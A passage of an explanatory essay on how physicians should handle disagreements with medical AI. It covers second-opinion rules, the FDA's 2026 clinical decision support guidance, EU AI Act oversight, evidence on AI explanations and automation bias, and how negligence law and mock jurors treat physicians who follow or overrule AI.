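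How much this matters depends on how far their errors overlap. In the table, the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer for 11 of 812 patients. Physicians' time is scarce, so it makes sense to spend it on the disagreements, where one of the two is certainly wrong. With the shared errors described above, they agree on a wrong answer for 55 of 900 patients, five times as many. The rule would also seem to take less of physicians' time, since only 10% of cases would produce a disagreement. A hospital that counted disagreements could mistake this for a sign that the AI was working well. It would do better to have a second physician review a random sample of the agreements.

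When the AI's agreement replaces a second physician's, it becomes part of what justifies the diagnosis, as the low risk scores did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. It is therefore odd for Kempt and Nagel to think their rule lets physicians rely on the AI as they would on any other tool.

### When nobody can validate the output

Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that patients accept a physician as an authority because the physician can apply general medical knowledge to a particular person and give reasons the patient can question. If an opaque output contradicts the physician and nobody can validate it, the result is a stalemate between the physician's reasons and the AI's record of accuracy. A physician who then adopts the output loses authority on that question, since their knowledge and experience do not help them interpret it. Funer concludes that the physician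 could not take responsibility for such a recommendation. Passing the choice to the patient would not help, because the patient cannot resolve the conflict either.

This conclusion is too strong in the breathless woman's case. Her physician can tell her, "I don't think you have a clot, but this program finds many of the clots that physicians miss, so I'd like to scan you." She can question that reason, and the physician can answer for it. The reason is based on the program's record rather than on her lungs, but a scan will soon provide evidence about her lungs.

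The stalemate is more serious when no such check exists, as when an AI predicts future heart disease from a heart tracing. Funer proposes that the more a decision affects the patient's life, the more insight physicians should have into how the AI reached its recommendation. The requirement could be looser when a mistake would do little harm, as with offering another scan in a year or two.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

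The table assumes that physician and AI have the same facts and are answering the same question. Pozzi and colleagues describe a disagreement that accuracy figures would do very little to settle. A 75-year-old patient with sudden breathlessness has a small clot in a minor branch of the lung arteries, as well as kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. PE-TER, a fictional program, recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would rather withhold the drug and monitor the patient closely. They agree that there is a clot, so it doesn't matter which of them is better at finding clots.

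Pozzi and colleagues want a physician who disagrees with an AI to work out first what the disagreement is about. They reject any general rule that the physician should defer to the AI, overrule it or consult a colleague. They complain that guidelines which let humans overrule an AI "when necessary" do not explain when that is. They also mention the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, in which staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

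The physician and the AI may disagree because they have different evidence. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard about the patient's earlier bad experience with anticoagulants, while the program may have had little more than the scan. A general practitioner in Partridge and colleagues' interviews made the same complaint about skin cancer, saying that "AI can't put the lesion into the context of the patient." Mishra suggests that the physician first form an opinion using only the information the AI had, compare it with the AI's, and then add everything else. That is hard to do after meeting the patient, but even a rough attempt would show whether the extra facts explain the disagreement. Where the software allows it, the physician can also enter the missing fact and see whether the recommendation changes. The AI may also have a fact that the physician lacks. If the breathless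 woman mentioned her flight in a waiting-room questionnaire, the program's flag may be based on that, and her physician can find it by reading her answers.

A physician and an AI can also have the same facts and weigh them differently. Both may account for the earlier bleeding, but how much it should count depends on how bad it was and on what the drug would achieve. Pozzi and colleagues note that both recommendations are cautious. The program's recommendation guards against another clot, and Dr Parker's guards against a serious bleed. Which danger is worse is partly a question of values, so the patient is the right person to ask. A second physician could only add another preference. Funer's worry about burdening patients does not apply here, because the patient doesn't have to decide whether the physician or the program is right about a medical fact.

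Sometimes the physician and the AI don't really disagree, because they are answering different questions. The manufacturer may have set the program to flag any patient with more than a 5% chance of a clot, while the physician who says "no clot" means that a clot is not the most likely explanation. Both might estimate the chance at 8%. A second opinion would then waste time, and the physician would do better to find out what a flag means.

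Two parts of Pozzi and colleagues' discussion are less convincing. They object that a second opinion could take too long, because a clot in the lungs needs prompt treatment. But Dr Parker plans to watch a stable patient, which should leave time for a telephone call. They also suggest that Dr Parker might compromise on a short course of the drug. This may turn out to be the best treatment, but lying between the other two is not a reason to choose it. Averaging two probabilities gives another probability, but a short course is a third treatment with its own bleeding risk. If Dr Parker is right that the patient needs no drug, a short course exposes the patient to that risk without any benefit.

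They conclude that no single protocol can handle every disagreement. That seems right, but a physician on a night shift still needs somewhere to start. The physician can start by checking whether the AI had the same facts and was answering the same question, which takes a few minutes and will sometimes resolve the disagreement. The arithmetic and the second-opinion rule apply to the disagreements that remain.

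### Evidence, adviser or fellow judge

The same flag leads to different actions depending on what the physician takes the AI to be. If it is evidence, the breathless woman has an 18% chance of a clot, and her physician orders the scan without asking anyone. If it is an adviser, the physician calls a colleague. If the colleague also sees no sign of a clot, the chance falls to about 5%, and under Kempt and Nagel's rule the two physicians outvote the AI. A 5% chance may still justify a scan, but the rule gives no reason to order one. If the AI is a fellow judge, the average estimate is 26% and she gets her scan. But the peer model would also give PE-TER an equal say in whether Dr Parker's patient should risk a clot or a bleed, which no record of accuracy could justify.

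Whether a physician should treat an AI as evidence, an adviser or a fellow judge depends on the system. A program that reads one kind of scan, with known error rates and no way to take in new facts, is best treated as evidence. The physician then needs to know how it performs on the cases physicians find hard, which cannot be inferred from its overall sensitivity and specificity. A language model that has the whole record and can respond to objections is closer to an adviser. An AI would count as a fellow judge only if it had the same facts as the physician and comparable accuracy on the same question, which is more plausible for reading an X-ray than for planning treatment.

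How to respond to a disagreement also depends on the physician. Clinicians interviewed by Partridge and colleagues saw AI as one tool among many, a check after they had decided, a second opinion on unresolved cases, or an expert guide to consult beforehand. They thought inexperienced colleagues had the most to gain from a guide, but those colleagues are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. Experienced clinicians mostly wanted reassurance about decisions they had already made. A physician who uses AI only for reassurance follows just the part of Kempt and Nagel's rule that treats a decision as settled when the AI agrees. The rule also requires the physician to respond to a disagreement, if only by recording why they set the output aside. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* treats such records as important when a court has to decide whether disregarding an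 AI was negligent.

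## Rules that require a physician to be able to review AI advice

To find out why an AI disagrees, a physician needs to examine more than its conclusion. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, but only if, among other requirements, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Companies can still sell software that does not qualify, but the FDA can first require evidence that it is safe and effective. The physician is therefore the main safeguard against bad advice from exempt software, while the FDA shares that role for non-exempt software.

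Congress could draw this line without deciding whether an AI can be part of clinical judgement. But the exemption covers roughly the software that fits the instrumental view, because the Act exempts software only if its developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on its recommendation.

### The four conditions

Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets each one. This guidance is not binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to regulate.

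First, the software must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment that measures the body. A heart tracing and a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor are both patterns, but a single blood pressure reading is not. Programs that read heart tracings, CT scans and mammograms are therefore devices, even if a physician can easily check their output.

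Second, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines. The difference between information and a signal can be small. A program that analyses an X-ray is a device, while one that analyses the radiologist's written report on the same X-ray may be exempt. The information must also have an accepted connection to patient care, so a heart-risk calculator would not qualify if it used genetic variants with no established relevance.

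Third, the software must support a health professional, such as a nurse or pharmacist, or offer them recommendations. Software is not exempt if it advises patients directly, or if it replaces or directs the professional's judgement. The FDA considers a ranked list of possible diagnoses to support judgement, but a single specific diagnosis or an instruction to treat to direct it.

The fourth condition is that the physician can independently review the software's advice. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which facts about the patient it uses, and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The physician should be able to see whether the test data included patients like theirs and in which groups the software performs poorly. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and point out missing ones. Software for urgent decisions does not meet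 the condition, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review its advice. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason, noting that it can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared.

This requirement can be demanding. In one of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, and the physician has time to assess the studies behind it. The program still fails the requirement because its developers do not adequately disclose which facts it takes from the patient's record, how breast density and ethnicity were distributed in their data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

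### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published an earlier interpretation of the conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed limits with no clear basis in the Act, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA replaced it without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

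The Act's four conditions stayed the same. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This covers a program that estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and one that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

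That last example is harder to reconcile with independent review. If a program shows the breathless woman's physician only "heart failure", the physician has to trust that it correctly excluded a clot in the lungs. A list with the clot in second place might have prompted the physician to ask about travel. Leaving out the alternatives influences the physician's judgement, and the FDA's policy permits this in exactly the cases where the program or its developer has classified them as unimportant.

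In 2022 the FDA treated time pressure as a reason to think that software directs the physician's judgement, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains. It now considers time pressure only under the condition about review. Urgent software is a device under either approach, but the new one makes more sense because the problem with urgent advice is that nobody has time to check it. The new policy on single recommendations doesn't cover urgent software, because it excuses only a failure of the third condition and urgent software fails the one about review.

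It is still not clear exactly which programs meet the review condition. At an FDA public briefing in March 2026, an official said that a program predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the condition, but that some other 24-hour predictions may pass (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

### Two invented products

Suppose an ultrasound scan has confirmed that the breathless woman has heart failure. Her physician uses a treatment planner, which reads her diagnosis, blood pressure, current tablets and kidney test results from her record. It ranks several drugs according to a named guideline, shows which of the guideline's criteria she meets, and warns that she has no recent potassium result.

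Suppose she had gone to an emergency department instead, where a clot alarm runs her age, symptoms, pulse on arrival and blood results through a neural network. It then displays the message "Probable clot in the lungs. Start anticoagulant now."

| Condition | Treatment planner | Clot alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses no images, signals or patterns | Met | Met, since it uses single measurements |
| Works with medical information | Met | Met |
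| Supports a professional's judgement | Met: it offers a ranked list | Not met: it gives a diagnosis and an instruction |
| Lets the professional review the basis | Met: guideline, criteria and missing result are on the screen | Not met: the decision is urgent |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

The new policy on single recommendations does not help the clot alarm, because the alarm also fails the review condition. But its developers could build a version for ordinary clinics that listed several causes of breathlessness, the facts for and against each, and the results of the developers' tests. That version might be exempt even if the same neural network produced the list. At the March briefing, the FDA confirmed that software based on a large language model can qualify for the exemption if it sufficiently enables independent review.

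The planner would lose its exemption and become a device if it also analysed her heart tracing, even if the physician could check its list of drugs against the guideline as easily as before. The rule about images and signals presumably exists because physicians often cannot check what software finds in them. That reason fits EchoNext well, but it fits the chest CT tool less well because radiologists could judge each mark for themselves. The FDA does allow summaries of patient data to be exempt, although a physician who reads a summary cannot see which entries it left out.

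### IDx-DR and evidence in place of review

Some devices issue a result without a physician reading the images. One is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Hanhart and Zohar describe it as the first autonomous diagnostic system in any medical specialty. It would not meet the Cures Act's conditions, because it analyses an image and gives a specific diagnostic result.

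For IDx-DR, the safeguard is evidence about the system's performance. Requiring family doctors to approve results they cannot check would do very little to catch errors. The disadvantage of relying on performance evidence is that nobody in the clinic is likely to notice a mistake. At the sensitivity of about 87% found in the trial of 900 people, the program misses roughly 13 of every 100 people who have the disease.

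Hanhart and Zohar add that, once cleared, such models do not change when clinicians overrule them. A doctor who distrusts a negative result and refers the patient anyway corrects only that decision. The next patient with the same problem gets the same wrong result unless there is a way to report the error and someone acts on the report.

IDx-DR, an autonomous system, needed the FDA's authorisation, while the treatment planner may reach physicians without the agency ever examining a study of its accuracy. That difference is reasonable if physicians actually review the planner's advice. If they mostly accept it without checking, neither an FDA review nor a physician's review protects the patient.

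### What the FDA is considering now

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text. The agency stresses that its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is for discussion and is not draft guidance. A language model can receive almost any question and give many different answers. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that this range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing.

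The agency proposes to judge risk by what the software does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity. In the case of the breathless woman, software at the lowest level might describe how physicians diagnose clots. At the second level it would recommend a scan, and at the third it would order one under a professional's supervision. At the fourth, fully autonomous software would order the scan by itself.

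The FDA is considering testing such software in a way modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Developers would first run it on standard sets of questions, then confirm its performance in a more realistic setting, perhaps with actors as patients or in a clinic where its output doesn't affect care. After sale, they might repeat the tests and have clinicians review a sample of outputs. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

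This would give regulators evidence similar to what people have about a human colleague whose training and record others have examined, but it would not help a physician tell whether a particular answer is wrong. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the FDA leaves open which generative software counts as a device. That question matters because MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although many physicians already put clinical questions to language models.

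Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments before the comment period closed on 19 October, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Formal guidance may be years away. Covington notes that the main guidance documents took several years to appear after a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019.

### What physicians and device makers ask for

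In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. It has also called for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that in November the AMA asked for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and for physicians to be protected from liability.

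In the AMA's example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information it used. Disclosing general performance data would not solve this. The physician would need to see the specific results the AI used and their dates, much as the treatment planner shows that a potassium test is missing.

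AdvaMed, the trade group for medical device makers, wants the FDA to keep using its current methods to evaluate generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because many systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to find. The device makers' objection is reasonable for low-risk products. But when physicians are less able to check AI advice while treating patients, patients depend more on someone tracking errors across many clinics, because a single hospital may see too few to notice a pattern.

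### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, whereas in the United States, a physician's ability to review the advice can exempt software from device regulation. High-risk systems include AI-based medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group.

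Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article explicitly names.

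A physician may be able to override AI advice without being able to check it. For example, a family doctor can disregard a negative result from an eye-screening program and refer the patient anyway, but the photograph gives the doctor no grounds for doing so. Article 14 calls for correct interpretation of an output, which is less than a review of its basis, and it does not require a physician to approve each result.

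Making physicians aware of automation bias may not help much by itself either. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had training in AI, but they still did much worse when the model's advice contained errors. Developers could do more by changing the order of work, for example by having physicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

None of this applies to medical devices yet, and existing European device law continues to apply in the meantime. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that triage emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that these requirements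 should no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would be regulated mainly under device law.

### Is there time to review the basis?

The "basis" of a recommendation can mean the evidence that supports it, such as a guideline and the patient's blood pressure, or the process by which the software arrived at it. When a model is opaque, a physician can often review the evidence for its advice but cannot review the process in the same way. For example, if a language model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, the physician can open the guideline and check whether the patient meets its criteria without knowing how the model produced the recommendation.

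Most of the FDA's recommendations concern supporting evidence and how well the software performed in tests, but the agency also wants the physician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A developer can show this exactly for the treatment planner, which matches facts to a guideline, but can usually offer only an approximation for a neural network.

Lack of time can also keep a physician from reviewing AI advice. A physician can read about a program's development once, before using it, but has to review the facts behind its advice for every patient. If that takes two minutes and the physician sees 25 patients a day, it adds 50 minutes to the day. The FDA considers whether the decision is urgent, but not how busy the clinic is. The breast radiologists in the US hospital had days to decide whether to recall a woman, but under three minutes to read her images. A program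 could have advised them on a decision the FDA considers non-urgent and still have left them no time to review its advice.

The FDA also has no set test of whether physicians can carry out the review. At the March briefing, an official said the agency might ask for usability testing if there was doubt, but it had no specific recommendations on what testing would show that a product qualifies. A developer can therefore display the right information without showing that physicians use it.

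### Do explanations help physicians catch wrong advice?

Showing an explanation beside each output seems likely to make review faster. The randomised study that Hanhart and Zohar cite, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), tested such explanations. In it, 457 US clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw advice from a reasonably accurate model on some cases and from a deliberately biased model on others. One biased model, for example, predicted heart failure whenever the patient was obese. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image that highlighted the areas the model had relied on.

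| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73% without AI. Explanations reduced the loss from biased advice by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance, even though some of them highlighted soft tissue that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

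An explanation can even make wrong advice more persuasive. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately than they did alone. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the important area marked on the image were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw similar images from earlier cases were correct 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians usually missed the errors with either kind of explanation, but the study did not test how they would have done without one.

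These experiments used invented or selected cases, and physicians might learn to interpret a program's explanations better after months of working with it. The results are still evidence against treating a displayed explanation as proof that a physician can review the advice. A highlighted area shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not whether the features there indicate disease, and a physician who could tell that from the image would need the model less.

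Explanations are more useful when they lead the physician to evidence outside the model. The chest radiologists had only an unexplained circle, but they could see from it where to scroll. The clot alarm could also direct the physician to evidence by displaying "recent long flight, from the waiting-room questionnaire" next to its warning. The physician could then ask the woman when she flew and examine her legs, which takes a minute or two and can reveal a mistake in the record. If the alarm displayed only "age, pulse and blood results: high risk", the physician would know which facts it had used but would have nothing new to check.

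## The standard of care: must a physician use or follow a more accurate AI?

Device rules determine which AI systems a physician can buy. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the physician should have used one of these systems or followed its recommendation.

A hypothetical 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the drug t-PA can dissolve the clot. Others happen because a blood vessel in the brain bleeds, and t-PA makes the bleeding worse. A radiologist therefore first checks a CT scan for bleeding. She reports none, and the emergency physician gives t-PA. But the patient had a small bleed, which grows and causes permanent brain damage. The patient sues the radiologist.

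### Breach and causation

The patient has to prove that the radiologist fell below the standard of care (breach) and that this caused the brain damage (causation). Each has to be more likely than not. A missed bleed doesn't by itself prove a breach. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, explains that a wrong choice makes someone liable in negligence only if it was unreasonable. The court compares the radiologist with an ordinary competent radiologist, so inexperience would not excuse her.

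Causation is fairly simple if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, since the emergency physician would then have withheld the t-PA. It is harder to prove if the complaint is that the radiologist worked without AI. The patient would have to show that a program would probably have flagged the bleed and that the radiologist would probably have acted on the flag. Suppose radiologists miss 20 of every 100 bleeds and an AI would flag 18 of those 20. The chance that it would have flagged this one is then 90%. But if the AI tends to miss the same bleeds as radiologists and flags only 10 of the 20, the chance is 50%, and the patient needs more than 50%. The AI could find 90 of the 100 bleeds in either case, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how likely it was to flag a bleed that the radiologist missed.

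Courts are also reluctant to decide one person's case from figures about a group. Berz cites an English case about oral contraceptives in which the court struggled with whether a statistical link to heart and circulatory disease could prove causation. A case about a CT scan can avoid this problem because the hospital still has the images. An expert can run the program on them and see whether it flags the bleed, provided the version available at the time still exists.

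### What physicians do and what they should do

The English test for breach comes from two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which sets off a seizure. Staff had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about these precautions, and the defendants were not negligent because they had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after a doctor failed to put in a breathing tube. The judges again found no negligence, but said that an accepted practice must also have a logical basis. According to Berz, courts have since used this requirement to question physicians who didn't use an available diagnostic technology, even where serious harm was unlikely.

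A radiologist who works without AI is therefore probably not negligent under English law if other responsible radiologists do the same and can give a logical reason. They could say, for example, that the program often mistakes old surgical scars for bleeding, but the fact that their department has always managed without AI would not be enough.

American courts have traditionally set the standard of care by custom, meaning what physicians usually do. In 2018, Nebraska's supreme court based the standard on "the customary practices prevailing among reasonable and prudent physicians" (quoted in Peters 2024). Under this test, physicians have no duty to use an AI that few of their colleagues use, however good it is. In the AMA's survey, only 17% of physicians used AI for help with diagnosis, though the share is probably higher in radiology.

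A profession that judges itself by its own habits can be slow to improve. The best-known attempt to prevent this is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a 32-year-old woman went blind from glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40 because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's supreme court found negligence even though the defendant had followed this custom. Few courts have gone as far. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes an official comment that the decision has been "roundly criticized" and that lawyers regard it as an anomaly.

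That comment belongs to a restatement of medical malpractice law, which the American Law Institute approved in May 2024. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its restatements do not bind courts, but judges often cite them. The fifth section listed in American Law Institute's *Torts* (2024) defines the standard of care. Physicians must show "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* says custom informs this standard but does not determine it. Those circumstances include available resources, so a radiologist in a small rural hospital doesn't breach the standard merely because a university hospital has an AI that hers cannot afford.

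It is too early to say how much this will change. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), a JAMA article, describes a move towards "a more patient-centered concept of reasonable medical care", but warns physicians that many courts will continue to rely on prevailing practice for now. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in March 2026, but in a case about free speech, not malpractice (Hunter, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*, 2026).

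English law and the restatement treat clinical guidelines differently, which may matter a great deal for AI. In England, a physician who departs from established guidance has to explain why, and a court may find a breach if they can't. Under the restatement, a physician can cite a guideline in defence, but a patient cannot prove a breach just by showing that the physician departed from one. If professional bodies in England and the US recommended an AI for brain scans, an English radiologist who didn't use it would have to justify that decision. In a US state that had adopted the restatement, the patient would normally still need an expert to testify that competent radiologists use the AI.

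### Why a better average may not be enough

Berz argues that even if an AI finds more bleeds than the average radiologist, no one has a duty to use it until regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and physicians have enough information to judge when it applies. NICE advises the British health service on which treatments and technologies are effective and worth their cost.

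Berz says that a physician should know what a program is for, where its training data came from and where it performs poorly before using it, and that each result should come with an explanation in clinical terms. Alongside "malignancy risk: 0.72", for example, the screen could show how much the size and growth of a lump contributed to the estimate, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data.

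Once these conditions hold, a physician who doesn't use the program has to explain why. It may have been unavailable or unsuitable for this patient, or the patient may have refused it, but a general dislike of AI would not be a sufficient reason. If an endorsed program gives a confident and explained recommendation within its intended scope, a reasonable physician should at least consider it and have a clinical reason for not following it. If physicians come to use a program routinely, that custom can take the place of endorsement.

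Berz argues against relying on accuracy alone, partly because a program can be more accurate on average but less accurate for people underrepresented in its training data. A duty to follow it would then help most patients but harm a few, which is a good argument against always following the AI. Berz also argues that a program that outperforms the average physician may not outperform a particular one. This is hard to reconcile with a standard that compares every radiologist with an ordinary competent one, since a court would not accept poor eyesight as an excuse for missing a bleed. The radiologist's own ability is more relevant to causation, because an AI makes less difference to someone who rarely misses anything.

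The requirement that each result come with an explanation also seems too strict for some programs. The chest radiologists in the US hospital could check their AI's marks without any explanation, and explanations hardly helped the clinicians who received biased advice. A better test would be whether the physician could check the output, explained or not. Berz partly allows for this. In a grave case, an output without a clear rationale may itself oblige the physician to investigate further, and a physician who confirms it by conventional tests can reasonably rely on it.

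Berz covers programs that find patterns in clinical data and leaves out generative AI. The framework would be hard to extend to a language model that physicians use for any question, because an endorsing body would have to specify which uses it had tested.

### When ignoring a proven tool becomes negligent

The legal scholars Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau expected the law to move the other way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, cite their 2019 article for the view that, as medical AI spreads, following it may become the legally safe course. The subtitle of the article warns of "a tort-induced over-reliance on machine learning". (Tort law is the law of compensation for wrongs such as negligence.)

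Ordinary negligence principles give this prediction some support. A well-known American formula says that a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

In *Helling*, the probability of harm (P) was one in 25,000. If the loss of sight (L) is valued at $1 million, an invented figure, P × L is $40. On this reasoning, an eye specialist should offer a reliable test that costs less than $40, whatever other specialists do. Suppose a radiologist can recheck a flagged brain scan in five minutes, at a cost of $20, and that doing so would prevent one case of brain damage, valued at $2 million, for every 1,000 flags. Each recheck would be worth $2,000, a hundred times its cost, so ignoring the flags would be hard to defend as reasonable.

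Berz replies that the formula needs figures nobody has. A physician seldom knows how likely the program is to be right about a particular patient, and so cannot calculate P. This objection is convincing when acting on the output is burdensome or dangerous, as with withholding t-PA from someone who may need it, but less so when the response imposes little burden. In the invented example, the second look would still be worthwhile if the estimate of P were fifty times too high.

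The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, because a physician can have a duty to look again at a scan the program flags without having to follow its output. A duty to look again could arise as soon as a program is in use and its flags are known to catch some bleeds that radiologists miss. It would do little harm to patients for whom the program performs badly, since the radiologist would still decide. A duty to follow the output needs much stronger evidence, including evidence about patients like the one being treated.

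American lawyers who commented in 2025 thought that a duty to use AI was still some way off. "I don't think we're there yet," one said in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025). In Medical Economics (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, advised physicians to use AI as a "confirmatory tool" for now. This is medically sensible, but it doesn't remove the legal risk, because the AI's output will sometimes differ from the physician's judgement and there will be a record of the difference.

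### One missed bleed, two ways to be liable

Suppose the hospital's AI analysed the stroke patient's scan. The patient can accuse the radiologist of wrongly agreeing with the AI if it missed the bleed, or of wrongly overruling it if it flagged the bleed. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which physicians may be liable for relying on a bad recommendation and equally liable for not using a good tool.

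A physician who mistakenly follows an AI program, or mistakenly overrules it, does not automatically breach the standard of care. On Berz's account, following an endorsed program is normally reasonable, unless the physician uses it on a type of patient for whom nobody has tested it or disregards other evidence that contradicts it. A radiologist would still have to read the scan herself, because the AI's all-clear is no substitute for a competent reading. Overruling the program is also reasonable if she has a clinical reason, for example that the bright spot it marked is a fleck of calcium that was already there on an older scan.

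A court learns about a radiologist's decision to dismiss an AI's flag only after the decision has turned out badly. If the AI flags 20 scans a month and half of the flags are false, she has to dismiss about ten of them to do her job properly. Nobody sues over those ten, so the jury hears about a flag she was wrong to dismiss, and already knows that the AI was right.

Aiersilan proposes holding the physician and the AI responsible for the diagnosis as a single unit. A court would then still have to decide who pays, but not which of them made the mistake.

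### What mock jurors decided

There are few precedents on AI and malpractice, and most claims settle before trial, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to members of the public. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 23 November, summarises two such experiments led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University.

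In the first study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, 1,334 US adults considered cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or missed a lung cancer and the patient died of the cancer. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether there was an AI, what it had found, and whether they were told its error rate, and then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many said no, and so sided with the plaintiff, the person who sues. The figures come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Cheng and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

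| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist fared clearly worse when the AI had flagged the abnormality. When the AI had also missed it, the result was not significantly different from having no AI (63.5% with the AI and 65.2% without, in the cancer case). Radiologists were therefore safer agreeing with a wrong AI than overruling a right one, but agreement gave them little protection unless jurors knew how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong. Such a low error rate suggests that the bleed was hard to see.

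In the fifth version, the AI had flagged the abnormality and participants learned that half of its flags were false. They sided with the plaintiff less often than participants told only about the flag. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that learning the error rate corrects this. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the second study, told AJMC (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence jurors.

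It is less clear that the figure should have helped the radiologist. If half of the flags are false, a flag by itself means a 50% chance of a bleed. The chance might still be 18% after a radiologist has looked and seen nothing, assuming she misses one bleed in five, reports a bleed in one in ten scans that have none, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. That is a strong reason to look again or ask a colleague before anyone gives t-PA. A good expert witness for the patient would point this out, but participants in the experiment heard no experts.

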